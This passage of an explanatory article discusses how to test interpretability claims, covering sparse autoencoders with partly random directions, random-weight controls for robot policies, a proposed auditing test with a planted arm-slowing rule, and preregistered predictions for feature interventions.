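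The same team then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping part of each SAE random. These are the main scores, where 1 is the best possible.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Descriptions that predict when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

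"Partly random" directions can still involve quite a lot of training. In the version that came closest overall, the feature directions could move away from their random starting points as long as the cosine similarity stayed at or above 0.8. That allows a turn of about 37 degrees, enough for a direction that began at right angles to a real feature to reach a similarity of 0.6 to it, which is far from random. When the team fixed the directions completely, the score for reproducing the activations fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts was also clearly lower, at 0.57 to 0.62. Training therefore does help, but random directions can still produce a score of 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a reason to give them up.

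### A random copy of the robot's network

These results suggest a simple control for robots, which is to repeat the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. The copy can't operate an arm, so the engineer has to feed it recorded images and instructions.

Swann and colleagues classified 97.4% of π0.5's features on LIBERO as memorised. If the same procedure classified 97% of the features in a copy with random weights as memorised, the figure would mostly reflect the recordings and the formula. If it gave 60%, training would be a much better explanation for the difference. They made a similar comparison with an image encoder that had never processed robot data, but that encoder had already been trained on other data. An engineer can use random weights to find what comes from the input alone, and the weights from before fine-tuning to find what the network had learned before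 the robot's own demonstrations.

To test what causes a movement, she would still need random changes to a working policy, like those that Grant and colleagues made.

### A robot with a planted rule

A harder test would use robot policies that contain a rule known only to the people who set the test. The rule might be to slow a simulated arm from 0.30 to 0.10 metres per second whenever a person is within one metre.

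The developers could train this rule into the policy using the method behind InterpBench. They would choose a group of neurons to represent "person within one metre", and penalise the network during training if replacing those neurons' activity doesn't change the speed as the rule requires, or if replacing other activity changes the response to people. Training only on demonstrations from a script that follows the rule wouldn't be enough, because the network might learn to respond to a warning lamp instead. Compiling the rule with Tracr would guarantee the mechanism, but the many zeros in the network's weights would make it too easy to find.

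They would then build 20 policies, ten with the planted rule and ten that replay a demonstration in which the operator slowed halfway to the tray. In the recordings the analysts receive, a person always walks up at that halfway point, so both kinds of policy appear to behave the same. The analysts can examine the weights and activations but cannot run new tests from outside. For each policy, they must say which kind it is and, if they think it contains the rule, which neurons carry it.

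If they tossed a coin for each policy, they would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A score of 15 would therefore be fairly good evidence that their method can tell a rule from a replay in networks of this size. If they identified the policies correctly but named the wrong neurons, they might have detected a side effect of the training procedure, and the method would be no use for changing the rule.

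### A prediction before the rollout

An ordinary robot has no planted answer to check against, but an engineer can still write down what her explanation predicts before she runs the test. Suppose she thinks a feature represents a nearby person and makes the arm slow down. She might predict that if she holds the feature at its usual value for an empty room, the simulated arm will stay above 0.27 metres per second near a person in at least 16 of 20 rollouts, and still pick up the cup. She should also predict that doing the same to randomly chosen, equally active features will keep the arm that fast in no more than 2 of 20.

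The prediction should rule out a specific alternative. The feature might only reflect that the arm is already moving slowly, just as a supposed "grasping" feature can reflect an arm that is standing still. If so, changing the feature should not keep the arm moving fast.

She also has to decide in advance how to count the results. In Grant and colleagues' injection tests, the result for X-VLA depended so heavily on whether ties counted that someone who decided how to treat them after seeing the data could have supported either conclusion.

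The test should include a task that wasn't used to find the feature. For the transistors that seemed specific to Donkey Kong, this would mean running a fourth game once with each transistor disabled. The game should start every time. If it doesn't, the disabled transistor isn't specific to Donkey Kong.
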